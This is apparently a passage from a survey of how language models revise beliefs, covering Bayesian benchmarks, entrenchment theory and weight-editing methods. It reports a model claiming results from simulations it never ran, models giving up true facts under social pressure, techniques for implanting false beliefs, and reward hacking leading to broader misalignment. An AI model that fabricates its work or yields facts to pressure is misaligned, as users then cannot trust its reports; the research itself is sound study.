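*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how models update over many turns of a conversation. In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one at a time, and predicts the next. A Bayesian who starts with no preference among biases gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(t + 2) after h heads in t flips, so 7 heads in 10 flips lead to 0.67. The seven models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026)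 reports that in repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B updated by about the right amount early on but by too little later.

In another BayesBench task, a model must use 50 film ratings to infer which of four types a viewer belongs to and predict that viewer's rating of another film. The table shows the average distance from the Bayesian answer, where 0 means a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

| Model | Type of viewer | Rating forecast |
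|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models were best at identifying the viewer, but their forecasts were further from the Bayesian forecasts than the smallest models' were. If credences are coherent, the forecast follows from the credence in each type and the ratings expected of that type. Some of the gap comes from the design, because the models were told only each type's average ratings, whereas the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. A model told that a type averages four stars may put nearly all its probability on four. Still, some models forecast better when the prompt named the type they considered most likely, so they had not been making full use of their inference.

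The two remaining tasks, judging social conflicts and assessing the urgency of symptoms, have no exact Bayesian answer. In the social task, models were less likely to blame a person when that person told them the story in conversation than when they received the same facts as plain text.

### Predictable changes of mind

A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind. If it expected tomorrow's evidence to raise its credence from 0.5 to 0.7 on balance, it should already have raised it. This is the martingale property, and He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use it to test reasoning on questions that may have no known answer. Across many questions, they fit the line

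change in credence = M × initial credence + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero. A score of 0.1 means that when one initial credence is 0.2 higher than another, the change that follows is on average 0.02 higher.

He et al. call a positive score "belief entrenchment", meaning a bias towards one's existing view. AGM's entrenchment ordering implies no such bias. An agent that ignored all evidence and never changed its credences would score zero, so the score does not measure plain stubbornness.

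They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about accepting academic papers. Another model read each step of the reasoning and estimated the credence it expressed. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions.

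Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found a flaw in the measure. An error that makes the initial credence look too high also makes the change that follows look too low, which lowers the slope. A simulated rational agent scored −0.035 before they corrected for this and 0.002 afterwards. Such errors would not explain the positive scores, because they make scores lower.

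### Newer models

The models in Pal and colleagues' study, BayesBench and the original Martingale Score study date from 2024 and 2025. Akke and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models chose batches of chemical and biological experiments, received the results and chose again. Even with the corrected score, all five overreacted to new data, and their first update was about three times as large as later ones. The original Martingale Score study had tested models reasoning without a stream of new results, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the task.

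Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the credences of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. They used 30 sets of related forecasting questions, some of which tested whether the models gave equivalent questions equal probabilities. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and law of probability tested. Asking related questions in one chat reduced the rate to 10 per cent for Gemini and to a single set for Gemma. Even a tiny mismatch allows a Dutch book in principle, so these rates do not measure the size of the errors.

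They also gave models invented proteins to classify, with every prior and likelihood stated in the prompt. Models that had to answer immediately were far from the Bayesian result, but Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 came close to it when they could reason first. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run. With access to a Python program, it ran the simulations and came close to the correct answer. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026.

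The protein results show that a model can apply Bayes' theorem to numbers in its prompt, but not that its parametric knowledge forms a coherent set of credences. Separate chats test this coherence better because the model can't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. Filbry and colleagues attribute the incoherence across chats to the lack of a persistent common representation, and recommend that AI systems for research keep an explicit record of their credences across conversations.

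## Whether a language model has an entrenchment ordering

AGM contraction uses an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctantly the agent would drop them, to determine which beliefs to keep when one has to be given up. A language model's credences would not be enough to determine this, even if they were complete and coherent. Researchers have measured several properties that could be used to rank a model's beliefs: the probability of a belief, its stability when the model considers other claims, and its resistance to persuasion or to changes in the weights. To work in the contraction rule, a ranking has to meet the five entrenchment postulates. Conjunctiveness is the hardest to meet, because it requires "p and q" to be exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of p and q.

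### Output probability

Any numerical score satisfies Transitivity. Coherent probabilities also satisfy Dominance, because a sentence is never more probable than its consequences, but they fail Conjunctiveness. If two independent beliefs each have probability 0.9, their conjunction has probability 0.81, which is lower than either.

This failure is enough to break the contraction rule. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to four possibilities about Arthur Green: 0.90 that he studied at the architecture school and is an architect, 0.06 that neither is true, 0.03 that he studied there but is not an architect, and 0.01 that he is an architect but did not study there. With a threshold of 0.85, the model counts as believing that he studied there (p), that he is an architect (q), and p→q. When the model gives up q, the rule keeps p if q ranks below "p or q", and keeps p→q if q ranks below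 p→q.

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| q | 0.91 |
| p∨q | 0.94 |
| p→q | 0.97 |

Both tests succeed, so the rule removes q but keeps two sentences that together imply it, which a genuine entrenchment ordering never allows.

Probability also fails Minimality, which requires all sentences outside K to share the lowest rank. A model may give one claim it doesn't believe a probability of 0.4 and another 0.01. An observer can fix this by treating all probabilities below the threshold as equal, but that doesn't solve the problem with conjunctions.

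### Leitgeb's stability theory

The same four probabilities give a suitable ordering if the observer uses them to rank worlds rather than sentences. The most plausible world in which Green is not an architect is then the one where p and q are both false, so an agent who gives up q keeps p→q and drops p.

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, developed a more principled link between probability and belief. A proposition X is stable, for a threshold t of at least one half, if

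P(X | E) > t for every E that is compatible with X and has a probability above zero.

A stable proposition therefore stays probable unless the agent learns that it is false. If t is one half and every world has nonzero probability, X is stable exactly when each world in X is more probable than all the worlds outside X combined. In Green's case, the set containing only "both true" passes this test, since 0.90 is more than 0.10. The set still passes after adding "both false" (0.06 against 0.04), and again after adding "only p true" (0.03 against 0.01).

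Stable sets always nest like this. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) explains that they therefore rank the worlds in the way AGM theory needs. The agent believes whatever follows from the smallest stable set. If it learns something that contradicts those beliefs, it uses the smallest stable set compatible with the new information. The probabilities therefore determine both K and an entrenchment ordering that meets all five postulates.

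This way of revising can conflict with the agent's credences. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for "both true", 0.30 for "both false", 0.20 for "only p true" and 0.10 for "only q true". The smallest stable set excludes only "only q true", so the agent believes that if Green is an architect, he studied at the school. The agent then learns that at least one of p and q is true. AGM revision keeps "both true" and "only p true", so the agent now believes that Green studied there and has no view about whether he is an architect. But conditioning raises the probability of "both true" to about 0.57, which makes it stable by itself. An agent who applies Leitgeb's rule to the new credences therefore also concludes that Green is an architect. This violates Inclusion, because that conclusion does not follow from the old beliefs and the new information.

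Mierzewski cites a theorem by Kelly and Lin showing that, under AGM revision, no sensible rule for turning credences into beliefs always keeps the beliefs matched to the credences. Leitgeb's later version of the theory, the Humean thesis, lets the agent adopt a stable set that is not the smallest one. This permits the AGM result in Green's case, but only if the probability required for belief drops from 0.90 to about 0.86 when the agent learns the news. Mierzewski sees no clear reason for this drop unless one already accepts the AGM postulates.

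Stability is also demanding. If an agent has a credence of 0.95 in each of twenty independent claims, there are more than a million worlds, and the smallest stable set excludes only the world in which all twenty claims are false. The agent may believe nothing stronger than that at least one claim is true. Yet each claim is stable if the agent considers it alone, with only two worlds, so what counts as believed depends on which questions an observer puts together. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that the theory may be too sceptical for real life, and *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects the idea that rational belief should be stable in this way.

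### Graded stability in language models

In their 2026 study using a three-way truth probe, Dies and colleagues adapt Leitgeb's idea to language models. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. To capture this, they define the graded stability of a believed statement P as the share of statements x, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which Pr(P given x) stays above a threshold. If this probability stays above the threshold for 880 out of 1,000 such statements, P's stability is 0.88. Leitgeb's own condition requires it to stay above the threshold for all of them.

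The non-disbelieved statements are those that the probe classifies as believed or suspended. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gives to any believed statement. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.56 across models and subjects. To estimate Pr(P given x), the researchers combined the two statements as "Given x, P" and trained another probe on the model's activations for such sentences. In the training data, the combined sentence has the same label as P when x is true or neither true nor false, and the label "neither" when x is false.

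The study covered 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, and scored roughly 700,000 to a million pairs of statements for each model and subject.

| | Cities | Drug uses | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the models' average stability | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Variation in stability explained by probability (median) | 46% | 39% | 47% |
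| Agreement between models on the remaining variation (median rank correlation) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Individual probability thus explains less than half of the variation in stability in a typical model. Some of the rest is systematic, because the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability across different models. This correlation was positive for 99.0 per cent of the pairs of models compared. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

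Dies and colleagues concede that this agreement may not come from relations among a model's beliefs. All the models received the same statements and the same kind of probe, so features of the statements or of the measurement could produce it. There is some reason to take this seriously. Among statements that are not disbelieved, the probe classes about half of those about cities and three-fifths of those about word meanings as neither believed nor disbelieved, and most of these concern invented things. "Norminsk is in Jamoates" has no bearing on whether Surat is in India, so placing it before the Surat statement should not change a coherent agent's credence in that statement. If the probe's reading for the Surat statement still falls below the threshold, the extra text seems a likelier cause than any connection between the two claims.

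The researchers also probed "x and P" and calculated the conditional probability from the result. This second method gave most beliefs a stability close to 1, and reversing the order to "P and x" changed the estimates, although the two conjunctions are logically equivalent. Still, the two methods ranked beliefs in a similar order, with median correlations between 0.71 and 0.81. The ranking seems more trustworthy than the scores, and entrenchment requires only a ranking.

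The study scored only simple statements and their negations, so it did not test Conjunctiveness. The definition does not guarantee Conjunctiveness, even for an agent with coherent credences. Suppose p falls below the threshold for 10 per cent of the statements x, and q for a different 10 per cent. Then "p and q" falls below it for at least 20 per cent, so its stability is at most 0.80, while p and q each have a stability of 0.90. Probability fails Conjunctiveness in the same way. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that stability under supposition at one time is not a complete rule for what persists when the agent actually learns something.

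### Resistance to persuasion

Dies and colleagues also tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability, and asked each model whether the statements were true. They then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "Hmm, I'm not sure that's right", and recorded how much the probability of the original answer changed each time.

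The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effect is small and uncertain. The median difference was between 1 and 3 percentage points, depending on the subject. The 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely positive in 11 combinations, entirely negative in one, and included zero in the other 24. Movement in either direction counts, so a belief can count as having moved a lot because the model became more confident of it.

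Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, put models under much more pressure. They define a core belief as one on which many other beliefs depend. Being certain of a belief doesn't make it core, since people can be certain of trivial facts. They chose five candidates: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. A user first contradicted one of these, for example by saying "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", and the model rejected the claim. The user then worked through an "adversarial dialogue tree", a branching plan of up to 20 challenges.

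| Kind of challenge | The user's argument |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | The model only repeats patterns from its training data and cannot know whether they are true. |
| Relational | Friendship or trust requires the model to agree. |
| Concession exploitation | The model's earlier admissions commit it to doubting the fact. |
| Meta-argumentative | The model's replies follow an evasive pattern and are not real reasoning. |

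None of these challenges supplies evidence about the fact. The researchers ran five fresh conversations for each model and fact. They counted a model as giving in if, in at least one conversation, it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgment. The results therefore show that a model can give in, but they don't measure how often it does.

All eight models available in October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough for each of them. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted Barcelona as the capital after agreeing that friends should trust each other. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o affirmed a flat Earth after the user argued that they couldn't verify their scientific sources. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship and lasted longer, but eventually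 gave in to epistemic and meta-argumentative challenges. Typically, the model first conceded that its confidence only reflects its training data, and eventually withdrew the fact.

Sokol and colleagues infer that the five beliefs did not have core status under these conditions. The models kept a belief while they had a rebuttal and abandoned it when they had none left, whereas someone with a core belief could admit to having no answer and still keep it. The researchers did not test people, and they leave open whether the models would have abandoned less central beliefs even sooner. Without a comparison to less central beliefs, the study provides no basis for ranking beliefs. The number of turns before a model abandoned a belief is not a basis for ranking either, because the challenges the model faced depended partly on its replies.

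Giving in is consistent with AGM, whose Success postulate requires an agent to accept any input. David Makinson's screened revision extends the theory to allow beliefs that no input can dislodge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the agent accepts an input only if it is consistent with a set of core beliefs, which no revision may remove. The dialogues are evidence that the five facts were not in such a set. Entrenchment, by contrast, determines which other beliefs the agent drops to make room for an input it has accepted.

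### Resistance to weight edits

Resistance to persuasion and resistance to weight edits both measure the smallest push that makes a model stop believing p, where the push is either an amount of argument or a change in the weights. In theory this is the best candidate, because it would satisfy the postulates if the model's beliefs stayed closed under logical consequence after every push. A push that removed a consequence of p would then have to remove p as well, so the consequence would be at least as hard to remove as p, as Dominance requires. A push would remove "p and q" exactly when it removed p or q, so the conjunction would be as hard to remove as whichever of p and q is easier to remove. Sentences outside K would need no push, and tautologies would survive any push. Maximality would require only that each other belief could be removed by a large enough push.

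Real models do not keep their beliefs closed under logic, and an example shows how the measure then fails for weights. Consider an output that is the sum of some inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The size of a weight change is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. If n inputs are active at strength 1, the smallest change that lowers the output by 0.5 has size 0.5/√n. Suppose two wordings of "Green is an architect" both produce an output of 1, but one activates 4 inputs and the other 16. Lowering the output to 0.5 takes a change of size 0.25 for the first wording and 0.125 for the second. The same belief then has two degrees of entrenchment, which violates Dominance.

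An observer could measure a belief's entrenchment by the smallest change that removes it under every wording, but that requires a list of all the wordings. It also does not account for logically related sentences. After such an edit, the model might no longer affirm that Green is an architect but still affirm that he is an architect in Atlanta.

### From scores to a contraction

The measures agree only in part. Probability and stability overlap, but each contains information the other lacks. Stability only weakly predicts how beliefs shift under mild challenges, and the core-beliefs study suggests that sustained argument can lead a model to abandon even facts it firmly defends at first, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Neither study compared these measures with resistance to weight edits. The measures may also all miss the usefulness that Gärdenfors had in mind, since a single observation can be more certain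 than a law of nature and still be the better one to give up.

None of the experiments scored the compound sentences that the contraction rule needs, such as "p or q", but an observer can calculate their scores. An argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, so the observer gives each sentence the strength of the best argument for it from the measured beliefs. Suppose the measured stability is 0.8 for p, 0.9 for p→q and 0.7 for q. The argument from p and p→q raises q's score from 0.7 to 0.8. "p or q" also gets 0.8, because it follows from p, and p→q keeps its 0.9. When the agent gives up q, the rule therefore keeps p→q and drops p.

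This method yields an ordering that satisfies all five postulates, provided tautologies are placed at the top. It would do so even with random scores, so satisfying the postulates is no evidence that a model has an entrenchment ordering of its own. To provide that evidence, the scores have to predict which beliefs the model itself gives up.

An agent's contractions reveal its entrenchment ordering, so an experimenter could tell a model that one of two unrelated beliefs is mistaken, without saying which, and check whether it drops the one with the lower score. In a similar test from 2024, which Sokol and colleagues discuss, Kim and Thorne presented models with contradictions and checked whether the models preferred explanations that preserved the more central facts. The models sometimes did, but they often treated all the claims as equally open to revision.

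## Minimal change when facts share the same weights

An entrenchment ordering determines which beliefs an agent keeps when it has to give one up. Someone who edits a language model's weights must instead choose among many settings of the weights that would produce the new answer. Editing methods usually look for a setting close to the old one. This resembles AGM's principle of minimal change, but "close" can mean several things.

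### Three measures of change

One could measure the size of an edit by how many beliefs the model loses or gains, how far its weights move, or how much its outputs change. These measures can conflict even in a memory with only two weights.

The memory stores two facts in two weights, (1, 0.5). A question about a fact produces a pair of activations, called the fact's key. The memory computes the answer by multiplying each activation by the matching weight and adding the results. A positive answer means "yes" and a negative one means "no". The first fact has the key (1, 0) and the second has the key (0.6, 0.8), so both answers are 1.

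Suppose an editor wants to change the first answer to −1. Only the first weight affects that answer, so the smallest sufficient change to the weights is (−2, 0), which has length 2. But the second answer then becomes 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, which counts as denying the second fact too. To keep that answer at 1, the editor must also raise the second weight by 1.5, which gives the whole change a length of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5.

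| Change in weights | Length | First answer | Second answer | Answers reversed | Size of output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −0.2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| (−2, 1.5) | 2.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The smaller change in the weights therefore reverses more answers. Here the edit that changes the outputs least also reverses the fewest beliefs, but this need not be the case. Lowering a hundred answers from 1 to 0.4 changes the outputs far more than moving a single answer from 0.05 to −0.05, yet only the second edit reverses a belief.

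The side effect occurs because the two keys overlap. Their dot product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the smallest edit changes the second answer by 0.6 times as much as the first. Keys at right angles would not interfere. If the second key were (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, editing the first answer while holding the second fixed would take a change of length 3.33.

Counting beliefs is also harder than it looks from the table, because a belief set contains every consequence of the two facts. Two basic sentences allow 16 statements that differ in meaning, and an agent with a view on both facts believes 8 of them. Each edit in the table replaces 4 of those 8. The shorter edit loses the second fact but keeps "the two facts are both true or both false", while the longer edit keeps the second fact but loses that statement. The longer edit is the smaller belief change only if basic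 facts matter more than statements that combine them.

### Rank-one editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated part of a real language model as a memory of this kind. To find out where the model GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, they gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the numbers for the subject's name, which usually made it lose the right answer. They then restored its internal states one at a time to see which of them brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a strong effect, mainly through the layers' feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. (Budding's doubts about where facts are stored concern this experiment.)

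Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes one weight matrix W in such a layer. A subject produces a key k, a list of activations, and the matrix turns it into a value Wk, from which later layers derive the answer. For the new fact, Meng and colleagues obtain a key k\* by averaging the activations that the subject's name produces after different snippets of text. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer without much effect on how it completes "[subject] is a". The edited matrix is

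Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the new value and the old one. C records how heavily other keys use each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the change along the directions that other keys use most. Λ is a column vector and (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is a row vector, so their product is a rank-one matrix.

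Of all the changes that make the layer return exactly v\* for k\*, this one alters its values for the other keys least, in total squared error. ROME therefore minimizes the change in outputs, but only the outputs of a single layer. In the two-weight memory, with C calculated from both keys, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75) and the formula gives (−2, 1.5), the edit that leaves the second fact unchanged. Without C, it gives (−2, 0), the shortest change to the weights.

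This stops working when we add a third fact. If its key is (0, 1), its answer is 0.5. The formula now gives a change of about (−2, 0.59), which lowers the second answer to 0.27 and raises the third to 1.09. With only two weights, no change can alter one of these answers and keep the other two fixed, so the result is a compromise.

On a question-answering test, ROME produced the new answer for 99.8 per cent of edits. It derives the key from the subject, which may explain the one-way edits that Chalmers describes. After an edit about the Eiffel Tower, a prompt with the city of Rome as its subject produces a different key, whose output the formula is designed to preserve.

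### Protecting other facts by projection

A later method, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts at once by spreading the changes over several layers. It trades off errors on the new facts against disturbance to the old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that trade-off in *AlphaEdit* by permitting only changes in the null space of the protected keys, meaning changes that have no effect on those keys.

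In the two-weight memory, the changes that leave the second answer alone are the multiples of (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying that pair by −2.5 gives (−2, 1.5) again, the only one of these changes that turns the first answer into −1. An editor could instead start from the shortest change, (−2, 0), and use projection to remove the part that affects the second fact. The result, (−1.28, 0.96), leaves the second answer unchanged but moves the first only to −0.28. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies the same weakness in AlphaEdit. Projection shrinks an edit whose key overlaps with the protected keys, so the edit may fail to store the new fact.

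Fang and colleagues estimated the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and then made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the model preferred the new answer and how it scored on questions about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed.

| | Unedited | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer, original prompt | 7.9% | 65.7% | 98.9% |
| New answer, reworded prompt | 10.6% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
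| Neighbouring subjects | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT, but the drop from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent is hard to reconcile with a guarantee that other facts are safe. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains why the guarantee fails. The protected keys typically use every direction to some extent, as the three keys did in the two-weight memory, so any change affects at least one of them. AlphaEdit therefore treats rarely used directions as unused. Each edit then disturbs the protected facts slightly, and the disturbance accumulates. Over 2,000 edits, it often exceeded the disturbance from MEMIT.

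Since shared activations cause the side effects, they should also help predict them. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) used activations from one middle layer to measure how entangled 11,427 facts were. Their measure's correlation with the actual side effects of edits was on average 62 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. The measure indicates which answers are likely to change together, so an editor could use it to choose which facts to protect or to check afterwards. It doesn't indicate whether those answers should change together.

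### Thousands of edits

One edit may do little damage, but a model used for years would need many. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the original success rates after 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The figures below show the share of edited facts for which each model still preferred the new answer to the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
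|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 8B fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by the end. The method also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are designed differently from those it was built for. Even where success rates matched the original ones, the edited models often wrote incoherent text, and it is unclear whether the edits or the published code caused this.

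A model can score well on edited facts even when its performance on other tasks has collapsed. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that three of five combinations of model and editing method fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits. Success on the edited facts stayed at 100 per cent throughout, and the scores on neighbouring facts looked normal. Measuring how much a model's outputs change can therefore miss severe damage if the test covers only the edited facts and their neighbours.

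The distance a model's weights have moved is a useful warning sign of declining general abilities, although it does not measure how much the model's beliefs have changed. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) followed models through 10,000 edits and found that their general abilities declined as their weights drifted. The direction of the movement also matters, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that a model's general abilities depend on a few dominant directions in its weight matrices and that repeated edits gradually disrupt those directions.

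One remedy is to protect the keys of earlier edits along with those of the original knowledge. Liu and colleagues prove that this changes the weights less in total than editing that ignores earlier edits. Simply making each step smaller also reduced the drift, but it made the edits less successful. The proof assumes that no two edits change the weights in opposite directions, so it does not cover an edit that reverses an earlier one, a central case for a theory of belief revision.

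The collapse does not seem inevitable. Liu and colleagues' own method remained effective after 10,000 edits, and Zhang and colleagues report good results with up to 20,000. *HiEdit* (2026), which also remained effective with up to 20,000 edits, selects which weights to change instead of updating the same ones every time. These tests mostly measure whether old answers survive, even though some old answers should change.

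### Consequences that should change

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact in a model also changes the beliefs that depend on it. They took facts from Wikidata, an open database, and arranged for some properties to make others likely. For example, Arthur Green's school makes it likely that he is an architect. They used these to generate a text of 204 million tokens containing 100,000 facts, and trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on this text alone. The model learned more than 90 per cent of the facts.

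A Bayesian model of the same text supplied the correct answer after each edit. It counts how often each statement occurs and adds one imaginary observation of every possibility. Suppose there are only two schools, and the text places Green at the architecture school nine times and at the law school once. The probability that he attended the architecture school is then (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83. If 80 per cent of architecture students and 10 per cent of law students become architects, Green is an architect with probability 0.68. An edit that moves him to the law school can count as 1,000 more observations of him there. The probability that he attended the law school then rises to 0.99, and the probability that he is an architect falls to 0.11.

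Hase and colleagues made 5,000 separate edits with a rank-one form of fine-tuning that other researchers had found competitive with ROME. The table shows how often the model's output matched the Bayesian answer.

| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| **All edits** | | |
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% |
| A linked fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% |
| The same property of another subject | 92% | 91% |
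| **Edits that should change the linked fact** | | |
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The linked fact | 97% | 1% |
| The same property of another subject | 91% | 90% |

The edits worked and left other subjects almost untouched, but when a linked answer should have changed too, the model got it right only 1 per cent of the time. It had apparently kept its old answers, which the edits had made wrong.

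An AGM agent could do the same. "Green studied law" is consistent with "Green is an architect", so an agent who learns the first may give up its belief about his old school and keep its belief about his job. This preserves more of the old basic beliefs than giving up both would. The Bayesian answer changes because the school was part of the reason for thinking Green was an architect, and a belief set does not record the reasons for beliefs.

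The experiment also included logical checks, such as whether the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The average error for negation was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after, and the error for "and" and "or" did not change. The model had memorized sentences containing these words without learning what they mean, so most of its logical errors did not come from the edits. However, the error between a statement and the same statement followed by "is true" rose from 0.40 to 0.52. Hase and colleagues concede that a larger model, with some grasp of logic, might respond better to editing.

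Results on models trained on ordinary text are better but still poor. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for two editing methods on 100 edits from RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks whether an edit updates the facts that follow from it and leaves other facts unchanged.

| | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences of the edited relation | 21% | 19% |
| Combining the edit with another fact, type I | 48% | 26% |
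| Combining the edit with another fact, type II | 0% | 0% |
| Preservation | 100% | 7% |

AlphaEdit's perfect score for preservation and low scores for consequences fit what its projection is designed to do. Even the low scores may overstate how well editing methods work. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9 per cent of the benchmark's test questions, the answer appears word for word in the edit, so a model can get them right by copying. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change the weights scored below 50 per cent in the original RippleEdits study, and supplying the new fact in the prompt worked better.

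### Training on synthetic documents

An isolated sentence gives a model little indication of what else should change. Synthetic document fine-tuning supplies this by training on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other texts written as if the new claim were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompting in *Believe It or Not*, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 24 false claims, ranging from a golfer turning down a contract to gravity obeying an inverse cube law.

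The researchers began each implantation with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. If gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, either the Earth's year has a different length or something else keeps it the same, and the claim alone does not determine which. In AGM theory, an entrenchment ordering determines such choices. Here the researchers made the choice themselves and wrote it into the documents.

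One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. After training on the documents, a model used the higher temperature in code for a smart oven, and the claim also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit, which received each part of the story as a separate edit, often implanted one aspect of a claim but did not produce a coherent set of beliefs.

When a second model argued against the claims for four turns, the models trained on documents mostly kept them, while prompted models often gave them up. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to adopt any facts given in a tagged list in the prompt. Those beliefs were stronger than the ones ordinary prompting produced, but the models still gave them up when challenged repeatedly.

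Even document training did not always produce one consistent view. The model with the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems but rejected it when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. The researchers also trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes failed only for the most plausible claims: all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The other claims left some trace in the model's activations, but not necessarily one of disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have relied on that difference.

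Without precautions, the method also tended to make the model bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. To keep the effects local, Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a special tag before each synthetic document.

Training may also change a model's answers without changing how it responds to later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this can begin to misbehave much more widely. Hoping to break the link between reward hacking and wider misbehaviour, they first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models came to describe it favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned when further training taught them to reward hack. Documents could predictably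 steer later learning when they added a new association, but were less effective at overriding an existing one. In AGM terms, this resembles two agents with the same belief set but different plausibility orderings, whose beliefs can diverge at the next revision.

### What the AGM postulates leave unprotected

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the AGM postulates allow full-meet revision, under which K\*p is just Cn({p}) whenever p contradicts K. An agent who believes that Green is an architect and learns otherwise may forget that Surat is in India. A language model that kept every edit but lost the rest of its knowledge in a similar way would be useless. Success and Consistency hold because the agent believes only p and its consequences. Vacuity does not apply, since it covers only inputs that do not contradict K. Inclusion holds trivially, because K+p contains every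 sentence.

Darwiche and Pearl's conditions prevent an agent from revising like this every time, but an agent that starts out ranking all the worlds outside [K] as equally plausible can still lose all its earlier beliefs in its first revision.

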